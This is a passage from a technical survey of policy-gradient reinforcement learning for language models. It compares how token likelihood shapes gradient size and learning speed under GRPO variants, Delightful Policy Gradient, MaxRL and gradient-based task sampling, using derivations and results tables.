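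Likely tokens contribute to learning even though their gradients are small. Training only on unlikely tokens can reproduce most of the immediate change in probabilities, but when Yang and colleagues masked the likely tokens for a full training run, performance on the puzzles fell significantly below that of plain GRPO.

Fang and colleagues address the imbalance by strengthening small updates. Their method enlarges positive advantages at positions with low entropy, where the expected squared score is small, and leaves negative advantages unchanged. It also damps very large updates and samples more answers to some problems. On six mathematics benchmarks, removing the enlargement from the full method lowered the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 41.6% to 40.3%. Adding only the enlargement to plain GRPO raised it from 37.2% to 37.6%. These averages cover three training runs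 with different seeds and suggest a modest benefit in mathematics.

### TR-GRPO and the argument from sharpness

Le and colleagues reach a similar remedy through a theory of generalization, the ability of a model to do well on problems outside its training data. They start from a bound on the loss over all problems. With high probability it is at most the worst training loss within a small distance ρ of the current parameters, plus smaller terms. To first order, that worst loss is

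training loss + ρ · ‖gradient of the training loss‖.

The second term measures sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises nearby. Unlikely tokens have large gradients, so the argument is that they contribute most of the sharpness. Token-Regulated GRPO (TR-GRPO) therefore gives more weight to more likely tokens.

The argument has a gap, because reweighting tokens changes the loss and the bound then applies to the new loss. Halving every reward, for example, would halve the gradient without making the policy generalize better. TR-GRPO also earned higher rewards than GRPO on the training problems, so better generalization cannot fully explain its results.

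Those results are larger than the ones Yang and colleagues obtained. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the 3-billion-parameter model on the puzzles and for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

| Task | GRPO | Reweighting | Lopti | TR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 39 | 53 | 54 | 63 |
| Mathematics, smaller training set | 38.98 | 40.01 | 39.59 | 43.09 |
| Mathematics, larger training set | 39.83 | 41.09 | 40.66 | 42.49 |

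Le and colleagues did not test TR-GRPO against the two earlier remedies. Their GRPO results in mathematics exactly match those of Yang and colleagues, so they may not have run that baseline themselves. The benefit also varies between models. On the puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 85% to 88%.

It is also unclear which weights produced these numbers. The published formula is

weight = α · [σ(π/τ) − μ], limited to the range from L to U,

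where σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). With the published settings (α = 2, μ = 0.25, τ = 9, L = 1.0, U = 1.4), the expression in front of the limits never exceeds 0.56. The lower limit then raises every weight to 1, which is plain GRPO.

Perhaps the code multiplies π by τ instead of dividing. That would fit the 39% accuracy at τ = 0.5, where every weight would be 1. At τ = 9, the weights would rise from 1.0 for tokens with a probability below about 0.12 to 1.4 for those above 0.33, a correction about as mild as Advantage Reweighting. The weights at τ = 7 would differ from these only for tokens with probabilities between about 0.12 and 0.42, and only slightly, yet accuracy was 46% at τ = 7 and 63% at τ = 9. Such a large difference in accuracy from such a small change in the weights suggests that chance differences between runs account for part of the gain.

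This reading creates another difficulty. TR-GRPO multiplies the weight by the importance ratio and then applies clipping, which drops a token's contribution once the product passes a set limit in the direction of the update. A token with a weight of 1.4 and a positive advantage would exceed the upper limit of 1.24 from the start, so the likely tokens in good answers would contribute nothing.

Le and colleagues also tried the reverse weighting, which replaces each weight w with 2 − w and so favours unlikely tokens. Accuracy was 39%, the same as for GRPO. Random weights gave 41%. If the dominance of unlikely tokens were the main obstacle to learning, increasing it should have lowered accuracy.

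To explain why likely tokens deserve more weight, Le and colleagues examined which tokens are likely. Among frequent tokens, those with the highest average probability were mostly operators, brackets and variable names, where one mistake can ruin a solution. Those with the lowest were mostly general words such as "particular" and "location", which a writer could often replace without changing the meaning. But an average over all contexts can hide the few places where an unlikely word starts a new line of reasoning. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a method that filters out only extremely unlikely tokens and protects other unlikely tokens from suppression. It reports stable on-policy training for more than 3,000 steps. Other researchers have reported gains from concentrating training on high-entropy tokens, which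 are often unlikely.

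## The case for giving unlikely successes more weight

If a model has most to learn from its rare successes, damping unlikely tokens could slow its most important learning. Several researchers argue that standard training already gives these successes too little weight. They point to the factor π(y|x) in ∇J, which can keep an unlikely correct output unlikely for a long time.

### How long a rare success takes to become common

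The simplest case has two outputs, a correct one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. The rewards are 1 and 0, so J = p. In the independent-logit model, the entries of ∇J are p(1 − p) for the correct output's logit and −p(1 − p) for the other. Under gradient flow, the limit of many tiny average updates, the gap between the two logits therefore widens at the rate 2p(1 − p). Changing this gap by a small amount changes p by p(1 − p) times that amount, so

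dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²,

where t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate.

When p is small, growth is slow for two reasons, one for each factor of p. The policy rarely samples the correct output, and a given rise in an unlikely output's logit barely changes its probability. Maximizing log p instead of p removes the first factor, because the gradient of log p is ∇p/p:

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)².

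Integrating the two equations gives the time until p reaches ½. From a small initial probability p₀, this time is roughly 1/(2p₀) for J but grows only with the logarithm of 1/p₀ for log p. The table also includes the natural gradient, another remedy for the slow start.

| Initial probability | Gradient flow on J | Gradient flow on log p | Natural gradient on J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
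| 0.001 | 506 | 4.0 | 6.9 |

Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 takes almost half of the 54 units of time in the first row. The log p column also describes supervised learning, in which a developer shows the model the correct output and trains it to assign that output more probability.

For a single prompt, the gradients of p and log p point in the same direction and differ only in length. At p = 0.01, switching to log p has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 100. The difference matters when many prompts share one learning rate, because a rate high enough for prompts with p = 0.001 could make the steps for all the others far too large.

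Sham Kakade proposed the natural policy gradient in 2001. It measures a step by how much the step changes the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters. It does this by multiplying ∇J by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, the average outer product of the score with itself. In the independent-logit model, the logit of output k moves at the rate Aₖ instead of πₖAₖ. With two outputs, this gives logistic growth, dp/dt = p(1 − p). The objective is still J, so the slow start depends on the softmax's logits as well as on J.

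### Plateaus near a second-best answer

With more than two outputs, the best one can lose probability before it gains any. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) examines three outputs with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the policy assigns them probabilities of 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05, so J is 0.861. The logits then move at rates of 0.0014 for the best output, 0.0367 for the second-best and −0.0381 for the worst. The second-best output has a smaller advantage than the best, but it is so likely that its logit rises 26 times as fast. As a result, the best output's probability falls by about 3% per unit of time.

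This happens because the worst output keeps J below 0.9, which gives the second-best output a positive advantage, so its logit keeps rising. When the policy is nearly certain of the second-best output, the best output's logit rises faster only if the best output is at least four times as likely as the worst. The natural gradient avoids the problem here, because it would move the logits at rates of 0.139, 0.039 and −0.761.

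In a simulation with these rewards and a bad starting point, ordinary policy gradient needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that gradient ascent eventually reaches the best policy. But Mei and Osband cite a 2023 proof by Li and colleagues that this can take exponentially long, even with exact gradients.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) compare training on the true rewards with training on rewards that are identical except that a mediocre output gets the lowest possible reward. They prove that training on the true rewards can take arbitrarily longer if the best output is unlikely enough at the start, because the policy first concentrates on the mediocre output.

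They found a similar effect when they used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to follow two formatting instructions at once. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. In those cases, rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. With other instructions, partial credit worked even though one instruction was much easier at the start, so initial likelihood does not fully explain when training gets stuck.

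Another remedy replaces the softmax. According to *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022), Mei and colleagues found that the softmax causes slow convergence and sensitivity to the initial parameters, and proposed the escort transform. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) gives the formula, in which each probability is proportional to |θₖ|^q for some q ≥ 1. For two outputs and q = 2, gradient flow on J gives dp/dt = 4p(1 − p)/‖θ‖², and ‖θ‖ stays constant. This is logistic growth again, so the time to reach ½ grows only logarithmically as the initial probability shrinks. To use the transform in an already trained language model, developers would have to replace the model's last step.

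### Evidence from translation and finetuning

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues looked for this slow start. They took logits that a translation model had computed over a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and trained them directly with REINFORCE. The reward was 2 for the target token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most likely at the start, and 0 for all others. The target became the most likely token within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In the translation model itself, when the most likely token was wrong, the target was outside the top three about half the time.

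When Choshen and colleagues trained the full translation model, its score on BLEU, a measure of similarity to a human translation, rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1, the score rose to 30.72. They suspected that much of the gain came from a more concentrated distribution rather than from the reward. Without a baseline, a constant reward makes every sampled token more likely, and the policy mostly samples tokens that are already likely. The average change in the logits is zero, but in their simulation the entropy still fell from 2.9 to 2.85 after one step. GRPO would not have this particular problem, because a constant reward gives every answer an advantage of zero.

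*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) disputes the explanation. In its experiments, training with constant rewards at a reduced learning rate improved BLEU by only 0.09 on average, and training a model on its own translations made its distributions more concentrated without a notable improvement. Sampling at a higher temperature, which selects unlikely tokens more often, moved more of the correct tokens out of the lowest ranks. The reward therefore seems to matter, and training can raise the rank of low-ranked tokens.

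Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, measure the difficulty of a prompt by how much the reward varies among the policy's outputs. Their Theorem 1 states that

‖∇J‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · σᵣ^(2/3),

where J is the expected reward for one prompt, L is the length of the output in tokens, σᵣ is the standard deviation of the reward under the policy, and γ is the largest factor by which the network can turn a change in its parameters into a change in the logits. If nearly every output earns the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, whether that reward is good or bad.

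The bound is very loose in simple cases. For two outputs with p = 0.01, it allows a gradient of length 1.29, while the actual length is 0.014. The experiments are more informative. Razin and colleagues trained two small language models on seven text-generation tasks. In three of the tasks, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no variation in reward. Reinforcement learning changed the reward on these prompts less than on others. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward variation and the size of its later change was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised training.

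Poor sampling could also explain this result, because a model cannot learn from an answer it never tries. Razin and colleagues therefore ran classification experiments with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They taught a network to spread its probability over several labels for each input, then rewarded a single label. When the network had not already learned that label, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training succeeded quickly. For a linear model, they proved that reinforcement learning takes time at least on the order of 1/σᵣ², compared with at most on the order of log(1/σᵣ) for supervised training. With rewards of 1 and 0, σᵣ² is p(1 − p), so these rates match those in the two-output example.

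Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and an entropy bonus all failed to help on NarrativeQA. Supervised training beforehand raised the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54. A shorter round, with 40% of the steps and 1% of the labelled prompts, achieved 96% of the full round's reward. Supervised training makes successes common enough for the standard weighting to work, but it requires correct answers from another source.

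### Delightful Policy Gradient

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, changes the weights themselves. He multiplies each sample's update by a gate,

σ(A · ℓ / η), with ℓ = −log π,

where σ is the logistic function, ℓ is the surprisal of the sampled output or token, and η is a temperature that he sets to 1. He calls the product A · ℓ "delight". An unlikely success has high delight, so its gate is close to 1. An unlikely failure has strongly negative delight, so its gate is close to 0. Likely outputs have little surprisal, so their gates stay near ½.

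The gate can at most double the weight of an unlikely success relative to a likely one, but it can reduce the weight of an unlikely failure almost to zero. With an advantage of 1, a success of probability 0.01 has a gate of 0.99, and one of probability 0.99 has a gate of 0.50. With an advantage of −1, a failure of probability 0.01 has a gate of 0.0099. Yang and colleagues' Advantage Reweighting reduces the weight of unlikely successes as much as that of unlikely failures.

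Osband's Proposition 1, which is about failures, assumes one prompt with a single correct output, equally likely wrong outputs, and a fixed baseline between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, the gate leaves the direction of the average update unchanged and multiplies the variance perpendicular to that direction by the square of the wrong outputs' gate. With 100 outputs, a baseline of ½ and a 50% chance of success, the misalignment between a large batch's update and ∇J (one minus the cosine of the angle between them) falls to about 4% of its value without the gate. A larger batch also reduces the misalignment, so this benefit disappears as batches grow. If some wrong outputs are likelier than others, the gate also tilts the average update slightly away from ∇J.

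Proposition 2 considers several prompts and leaves out the baseline, so that only correct outputs produce updates. Let vₙ be the score of the correct output for prompt n, and pₙ its probability. The three average updates are

- standard policy gradient: Σ pₙ vₙ
- supervised learning: Σ vₙ
- gated policy gradient with η = 1: Σ [pₙ / (1 + pₙ)] vₙ.

If the vectors vₙ are perpendicular to each other and the pₙ are not all equal, the gated update is closer in direction to the supervised update than the standard update is. This holds for any η above ½, even with unlimited samples.

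Osband tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The network guessed a digit and received feedback only on whether the guess was right. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the gate closed about half of the gap between ordinary policy gradient and supervised training. With one guess per image, it matched the error that ordinary policy gradient approached only as the number of guesses per image grew without limit, so lower variance alone cannot explain the improvement.

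Osband also trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to write a sequence of tokens backwards. On sequences of ten binary tokens, the gated method's regret (its shortfall from the best possible reward) was below 0.01. After tuning, regret was about 0.03 for PPO, a widely used method with clipping, and about 0.08 for PMPO, which weights samples by advantage alone. The gated method also did best in all eight variants of the task, and its lead grew with longer sequences and larger vocabularies. These transformers had only two layers, and Osband leaves open whether the benefit extends to large language models.

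The gated update may not help much with very rare successes, because p/(1 + p) is almost equal to p when p is small. The standard update weights a prompt with p = 0.01 ten times as heavily as one with p = 0.001, and the gated update weights it 9.9 times as heavily. In the two-output example without a baseline, the gated method takes 57 units of time to raise p from 0.01 to ½, compared with 54 for the standard method. Doubling the learning rate, to make up for gates near ½ on likely outputs, reduces this to 28, which is still ten times as long as for log p. The gate could be more useful on MNIST, where even a random guess is right one time in ten.

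Mei and Osband nevertheless report an escape time that is logarithmic in the initial probability ratio. They study the limit of η = 0, which drops every sample with a negative advantage. For K outputs, their bound on the time until the best output catches up with the likely one, or the policy leaves the region that the theorem covers, is

[4K / (Δ ε₀)] · log(initial ratio of the likely output to the best one),

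where Δ is the difference in reward between those two and ε₀ is the initial probability of all outputs other than the likely one. With two outputs, ε₀ is p₀ itself, and the bound grows faster than 1/p₀.

The main improvement is in cases with a third, worse output. In the example with probabilities of 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05, dropping the worst output's update makes the best output's logit rise slightly faster than the second-best's (0.0010 against 0.0009). At the usual temperature of 1, the best output's logit still rises more slowly (0.0008 against 0.0036), but the gap is much smaller than under the standard update. Mei and Osband also trained MNIST networks to give the same wrong digit for every image, for up to 10,000 steps, before rewarding correct guesses. Longer pretraining made ordinary policy gradient perform worse but hardly changed the gated method's final error.

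### Which prompts get the most gradient

When an image classifier is trained by policy gradient, an image it gets right 50% of the time contributes a gradient about 25 times as large as one it gets right 99% of the time. Each image's gradient is a coefficient pₙ times a score vₙ. The length of a softmax score is roughly 1 − p, so the gradient has a length of about p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the first image and 0.01 for the second. To motivate the method, Osband claims that the 99% image contributes the larger gradient, but only its coefficient is larger, at 0.99 compared with 0.5.

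The table gives these lengths with respect to the logits, leaving out a factor between 1 and √2.

| Probability of success | Coefficient p | Standard policy gradient | Gated, η = 1 | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0050 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.999 |

The mistake does not affect Proposition 2, because Osband's proofs only require the vectors vₙ to be perpendicular, whatever their lengths. The proofs show that the standard update favours well-solved images relative to the supervised update. Since the supervised update gives those images very little of the gradient, this does not show that they take up most of it under the standard update.

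In the table, an image that the classifier gets right 1% of the time produces a standard policy gradient no larger than one that it gets right 99% of the time, although the classifier has far more room to improve on the first image. Under supervised learning, the first image's gradient is 99 times as large as the second's. Standard policy gradient gives the most weight to prompts that the model solves about half the time and little weight to those it almost always or almost never solves.

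### Removing the success rate from the weights

Developers can get the supervised weighting without labels by maximizing the average of log p over prompts, where p is now the total probability of all correct outputs to a prompt. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, call this MaxRL. Their derivation uses the series

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

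The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent answers are all wrong, so pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Taking gradients gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + … .

Standard reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The later terms matter most when p is small, because they reward a model for finding a correct answer at least once in many attempts.

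In practice nobody knows p, so MaxRL estimates it from N sampled answers. The update is the average score of the correct answers, or zero if there are none. According to *RL2ML* (2026), the average of this update equals the sum of the first N terms of the series. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same result as a prompt weight. Standard policy gradient amounts to imitating the policy's own correct answers with a weight of p on each prompt, and MaxRL replaces this weight with 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the probability that at least one of the N answers is correct. The two methods are the same when N = 1.

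This limits how much MaxRL can help with the hardest prompts. With 16 samples, a prompt at p = 0.001 has a weight of 0.016, which is 16 times its standard weight but only a sixtieth of the weight of a prompt at 0.5. In the two-output example, the average update with 16 samples takes 5.2 units of time to raise p from 0.01 to ½ and about 34 to raise it from 0.001. These times are much shorter than the 54 and 506 for J, but the exact gradient of log p takes only 4.0 from 0.001.

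*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends MaxRL to graded rewards between 0 and 1. Song and colleagues describe the model as imitating its own answers that score above a reward threshold, averaged over all thresholds, with every prompt again weighted equally. GRPO also gives hard prompts more weight, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

MaxRL changes the balance between prompts, but correct outputs to the same prompt still count in proportion to their probabilities. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) address this imbalance in *Rewarding the Unlikely*. They found that GRPO has a "rank bias", which means it mostly reinforces correct answers that were already likely. According to *CoRPO* (2025), this concentrates probability on a narrow set of solutions.

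He, Fried and Welleck trained a two-layer network with GRPO for 200 steps. On an easy version of the task, pass@k improved for every k from 1 to 32. On the harder versions, pass@32 fell during training, almost to chance level in the hardest case. They then added an "unlikeliness reward", which favours unlikely correct answers. This made the increases in probability much more even across likely and unlikely solutions and significantly improved pass@32 in the hardest case. The independent-logit model predicts the same rank bias. However, the network was very small, and a better chance of finding at least one solution in many attempts does not imply a higher J.

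### What the extra weight costs

If the aim is to raise J, the standard weighting is best for a single small step because it follows ∇J. Osband accepts this and proves it for his own setting, where a coefficient proportional to pₙ gives the largest immediate increase in the sum of the pₙ. But he argues that the best single step may not lead to the best long-run result, because raising pₙ on an easy prompt increases its coefficient and gives that prompt a larger share of later updates. In a simulation with 100 independent prompts and exact gradients, the gated method overtook the standard one, though every prompt was solvable and none competed with another for parameters.

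Maximizing log p also changes the goal. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, although the second adds 400 times as much to J. If the model can eventually solve every prompt, both objectives lead to the same result. Otherwise, or if training stops early, a developer who wants the highest average accuracy may prefer the standard weighting.

When prompts share parameters, a gate can make training settle on a worse policy. Mei and Osband give an example with two equally frequent situations, where a single parameter sets the probability p of taking an action in both. The action earns 10 in one situation and −100 in the other, and declining it earns 0. The expected reward J is −45p, so the best policy never takes the action, and standard policy gradient finds that policy. With the gate at η = 0, training settles at p = 1/11, where J is about −4. At η = 1 it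 can settle near p = 0.116, which is slightly worse. The gate suppresses the large penalty because the action is unlikely and its advantage in that situation is negative.

*CoRPO* describes another result that weighs against reducing the updates from failures. Zhu and colleagues found that training only on incorrect answers, by making them less likely, improved pass@k at every k, while reinforcing only correct answers reduced diversity. Their experiment did not separate likely failures from unlikely ones, so it does not test Osband's gate directly.

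A grader can also reward a wrong answer by mistake, and a rewarded answer is more likely to be wrong when success is rare. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model solves a prompt half the time, 99% of the accepted answers are correct, but if it solves the prompt once in a thousand tries, only 9% are. A method that gives the second kind of prompt more weight mostly teaches the model to repeat wrong answers that the grader accepted.

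The standard weighting delays genuine discoveries, but it also offers some protection against grading errors by slowing their spread. Shang and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ only on outputs that are improbable at the start, training on either one produces nearly the same policy for a while. Their guarantee is weak, because the initial probability it allows for those outputs shrinks exponentially with training time, but the two-output example also shows the protection. If the output with probability 0.001 is a grading error, gradient flow on J takes 506 units of time to raise its probability to one half, while gradient flow on log p takes 4.0.

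The practical effect of such errors is less clear. Shang and colleagues tried to predict which of 13 reward models would train a language model best. Giving less weight to a reward model's mistakes on improbable answers did not consistently improve the predictions.

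## One update measured in four ways

The three positions rest on measurements of different quantities. A single update in the independent-logit model is enough to calculate and compare them.

### The calculation

Suppose a prompt has one correct output, with probability p. The remaining probability is spread thinly over a very large number of wrong outputs, so their squared probabilities sum to almost zero. The correct output has a reward of 1 and the wrong ones have a reward of 0, so J = p. The model trains on the correct output with w = 1.

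The score of the correct output has the entry 1 − p at that output's logit and, at every other logit, minus the probability of the corresponding wrong output. Its squared length is (1 − p)² plus the sum of the squared probabilities of the wrong outputs. That sum is negligible, so the length is about 1 − p.

The update moves the logits by η times the score. The gradient of log p is also the score, so to first order log p changes by

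η s · s = η(1 − p)².

A small change in log p changes p by p times that amount. The first-order gain in J is therefore

ηp(1 − p)²,

which agrees with the exact gain formula for this model.

This is the gain once the model has the correct output to train on. In on-policy training the model samples that output with probability p. If wrong outputs produce no update, the average gain per sampled answer is

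ηp²(1 − p)².

This average also equals η‖∇J‖², because the average update is η∇J and the first-order gain is the update's inner product with ∇J. The table gives all four quantities per unit of learning rate.

| p | Length of the score | Change in log p | Gain in J | Gain in J × chance of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.0010 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.0098 | 0.0001 |
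| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.081 | 0.0081 |
| 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.148 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.0081 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

When p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the score gets 10% longer, the gain in J falls to about 1/8 of its previous value, and the average gain per sampled answer falls to about 1/83. Depending on the measure, the update for a rarer output can therefore look slightly stronger, much weaker or almost negligible.

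### The peak at one third

The derivative of p(1 − p)² is (1 − p)(1 − 3p), which is positive below p = 1/3 and negative above it. The gain from an update on a correct output therefore increases with the output's probability only up to one third. As p rises, a given change in log p adds more to J, but the score shrinks, and above one third the shrinking score matters more. An update on a correct output with probability 0.9 gains slightly less than one on a correct output with probability 0.01.

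The location of the peak does not depend on how the wrong outputs divide the remaining probability, as long as their relative shares stay the same as p changes. The squared length of the score is then (1 − p)² times a constant between 1 and 2, which does not affect where the peak falls. The constant is 2 when there is only one wrong output, so the growth rate in the two-output example was 2p²(1 − p)².

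In a real network, if a prompt has one correct output and wrong outputs earn 0, the gain for that prompt is still p times the squared length of the score. But the length may shrink at a different rate as p rises. If the squared length fell in proportion to 1 − p instead of (1 − p)², the gain would peak at p = 1/2.

Each row of the table describes a different policy, so the peak at one third is consistent with the earlier result that, of two correct outputs to the same prompt, the likelier one always has the larger gain. Suppose a policy assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 to two correct outputs and spreads the rest thinly over wrong ones. Training on the first raises J by 0.04 per unit of learning rate, even though its probability is well above one third, while training on the second lowers J by 0.04.

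The step size also affects which outputs gain the most probability. At a learning rate of 1, the largest gain, found by recomputing the softmax, is near p = 0.27, because a large step can carry a less likely output through the range where its probability rises fastest.

If the weight is the advantage, with the expected reward as the baseline, then w = 1 − p for the correct output. The gain becomes p(1 − p)³, and its peak moves down to p = 1/4. Wrong outputs now produce updates too, each with a weight of −p. Averaged over samples, the correct output contributes p²(1 − p)³ to the improvement and the wrong ones contribute p³(1 − p)². The total is again p²(1 − p)², because a baseline doesn't change the average update. Wrong outputs account for a fraction p of the improvement, so if a model succeeds nine times out of ten, nine-tenths of its expected improvement on that prompt comes from updates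 on wrong outputs.

### Which measure each view relies on

Yang and colleagues rely on the length of the score for each token. In the table, this length is largest when p is close to zero, where the gain in J is tiny.

Zhou and colleagues rely on the gain in J. They supply correct answers that the model would hardly ever sample, so they have no reason to multiply that gain by the probability of sampling them. Correct answers to the hard problems they had in mind have probabilities far below one third, where the gain rises with likelihood. But their general claim that the improvement is large when the output is likely fails for outputs already close to certain.

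The researchers who favour rare successes object to measuring an update by the average gain in p per sampled answer, which is about a millionth at p = 0.001 and a sixteenth at p = 0.5. They prefer to measure the change in log p. In the example, MaxRL with a known success probability would raise the average change in log p per sampled answer from p(1 − p)² to (1 − p)², which is largest for the rarest successes.

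These claims are compatible. A rare correct output can change the parameters a lot, add little to J in that step, and still deserve extra weight if the aim is to solve more prompts eventually. The remaining disagreement is about which aim developers should choose and whether these simplified calculations predict how real networks behave.

The phrase "gradient norm" has added to the confusion because it can refer to the length of either the score of one sampled output or the average gradient for a prompt. In the example, the score has length 1 − p and the average gradient has length p(1 − p). A rare success therefore has a long score even though the average gradient for its prompt is short. *LearnAlign* (2025), which presents a method for choosing training problems, also derives the factor p(1 − p). *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that the average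 gradient has length at least p(1 − p) when there is a single correct output and rewards are 1 and 0.

The two can also get mixed up in measurements. Averaging the updates from B independent samples gives an estimate of ∇J, but sampling noise makes the estimate too long. In the example, its average squared length is

p²(1 − p)² · [1 + (1 − p)/(pB)].

At p = 0.01, this is 100 times the true value with one sample and still 1.8 times the true value with 128. With small batches, a prompt that the model rarely solves can appear to have a large gradient when most of the measured length is noise.

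### Whether longer gradients mean faster learning

Some methods for choosing training data favour problems that cause large parameter updates. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) instead rewards answers that produce short gradients, on the theory that a short gradient means the parameters are close to a stationary point. If these gradients behave like the scores in the table, such a reward favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability, whether or not they are correct. The paper also reports that gradients tend to get shorter as answers get longer, even when the answers are no better, so a model could increase its reward by writing longer answers.

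In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2026, first circulated in October 2025), Wu, Samanta and colleagues tested whether tasks with larger gradients improve faster. They used GRPO to train three language models with between 3 and 7 billion parameters. One set of runs combined programming, a number puzzle called Countdown, competition mathematics from the MATH dataset, and questions about financial reports. Another set combined MATH with basic arithmetic and DeepScaleR, a harder mathematics dataset. They sampled every task with equal probability, so differences in dataset size could not distort the comparison.

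To remove sampling noise, Wu and colleagues split each batch in half and took the inner product of the two halves' average gradients. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so on average it cancels and leaves the squared length of the true gradient. To save time, they computed this only for the network's last attention block, but when they checked earlier blocks in one model, they found the same ordering of tasks. They defined the learning gain at a step as the average training reward over the following steps minus the average over the preceding ones, using windows of 75 steps for the four tasks and 25 for the mathematics tasks.

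The squared gradient norm generalizes the p²(1 − p)² in the last column of the table. If the tasks' gradients pointed in unrelated directions, a task with 33 times the squared norm should improve 33 times as fast to first order. In the 7-billion-parameter model, arithmetic reached squared norms up to 33 times those of the other mathematics tasks, but its learning gains in the second half of training were the lowest of the three mathematics tasks. Programming had squared norms up to 15 times those of MATH, but its gains were among the lowest of the four tasks.

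Within a single task, gradients and learning gains did tend to fall together as training went on. Wu and colleagues explain the difference with two standard constants from optimization theory. One limits how fast a function's slope can change, and the other sets how steep the function must be when it is far from its optimum. Together they bound the ratio of the squared gradient to the remaining room for improvement. Each task has its own constants, so the same gradient can correspond to different amounts of room for improvement.

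The independent-logit example suggests that the argument can fail within a task as well. The room for improvement on a prompt is 1 − p, so the ratio of the squared gradient to the room for improvement is p²(1 − p), which falls to zero as p does. A prompt with p = 0.01 has almost twice as much room for improvement as one with p = 0.5, but its squared gradient is about 640 times smaller.

Wu and colleagues also tried sampling tasks with longer gradients more often. Their method, gradient-proportional sampling, chooses tasks with probabilities given by a softmax of gradient norm divided by a temperature, with a minimum of 10% per task. At the temperature of 0.01 used in the main experiments, a norm that is larger by 0.03 multiplies a task's weight by about 20, so the method favors tasks with long gradients far more than proportional sampling would. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

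| Model | Four tasks, equal sampling | Four tasks, by gradient | Mathematics, equal sampling | Mathematics, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 50.5 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

Five of the six averages fell. For the two Qwen models, most of the drop across the four tasks came from Countdown, where scores fell by 7.5 and 6 percentage points. Arithmetic accuracy could barely improve because it was already between 95% and 99% under equal sampling.

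These differences may largely be noise. At a temperature of 0.1, the sampling probabilities were nearly equal, yet Llama averaged 43.7% on the four tasks, 2.9 points below its result with equal sampling. That gap is larger than four of the five drops in the table. Wu and colleagues write that lower temperatures consistently reduced performance, but their figures show a steady decline only for Qwen2.5-3B. The test provides no evidence that favouring long gradients helps and only weak evidence that it hurts. Wu and colleagues claim only that gradient length is an unreliable guide to learning gains.

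They could not find the cause of the imbalance. The tasks' rewards, advantage sizes, and prompt and answer lengths did not explain it. Tasks also differ in how strongly their scores depend on the shared parameters, and the independent-logit model cannot represent this difference.

The comparison between prompts can look different when the method changes the weights. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that MaxRL produced larger gradients on harder prompts. In maze problems and grade-school mathematics, it also kept a larger share of the training tasks solvable at least once in a group of attempts than GRPO and a related method did. Larger gradients on hard prompts accompanied learning here, but because MaxRL enlarged them by changing the weights, this does not show that a naturally large gradient predicts improvement.

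### Whether first-order predictions come true

The gain in J uses the direction of the update as well as its length, so it should predict improvement better than the gradient norm does. It is still only a linear approximation. *h1* (2025), which trains models to reason over longer chains of steps, gives a lower bound on the average improvement that includes the error:

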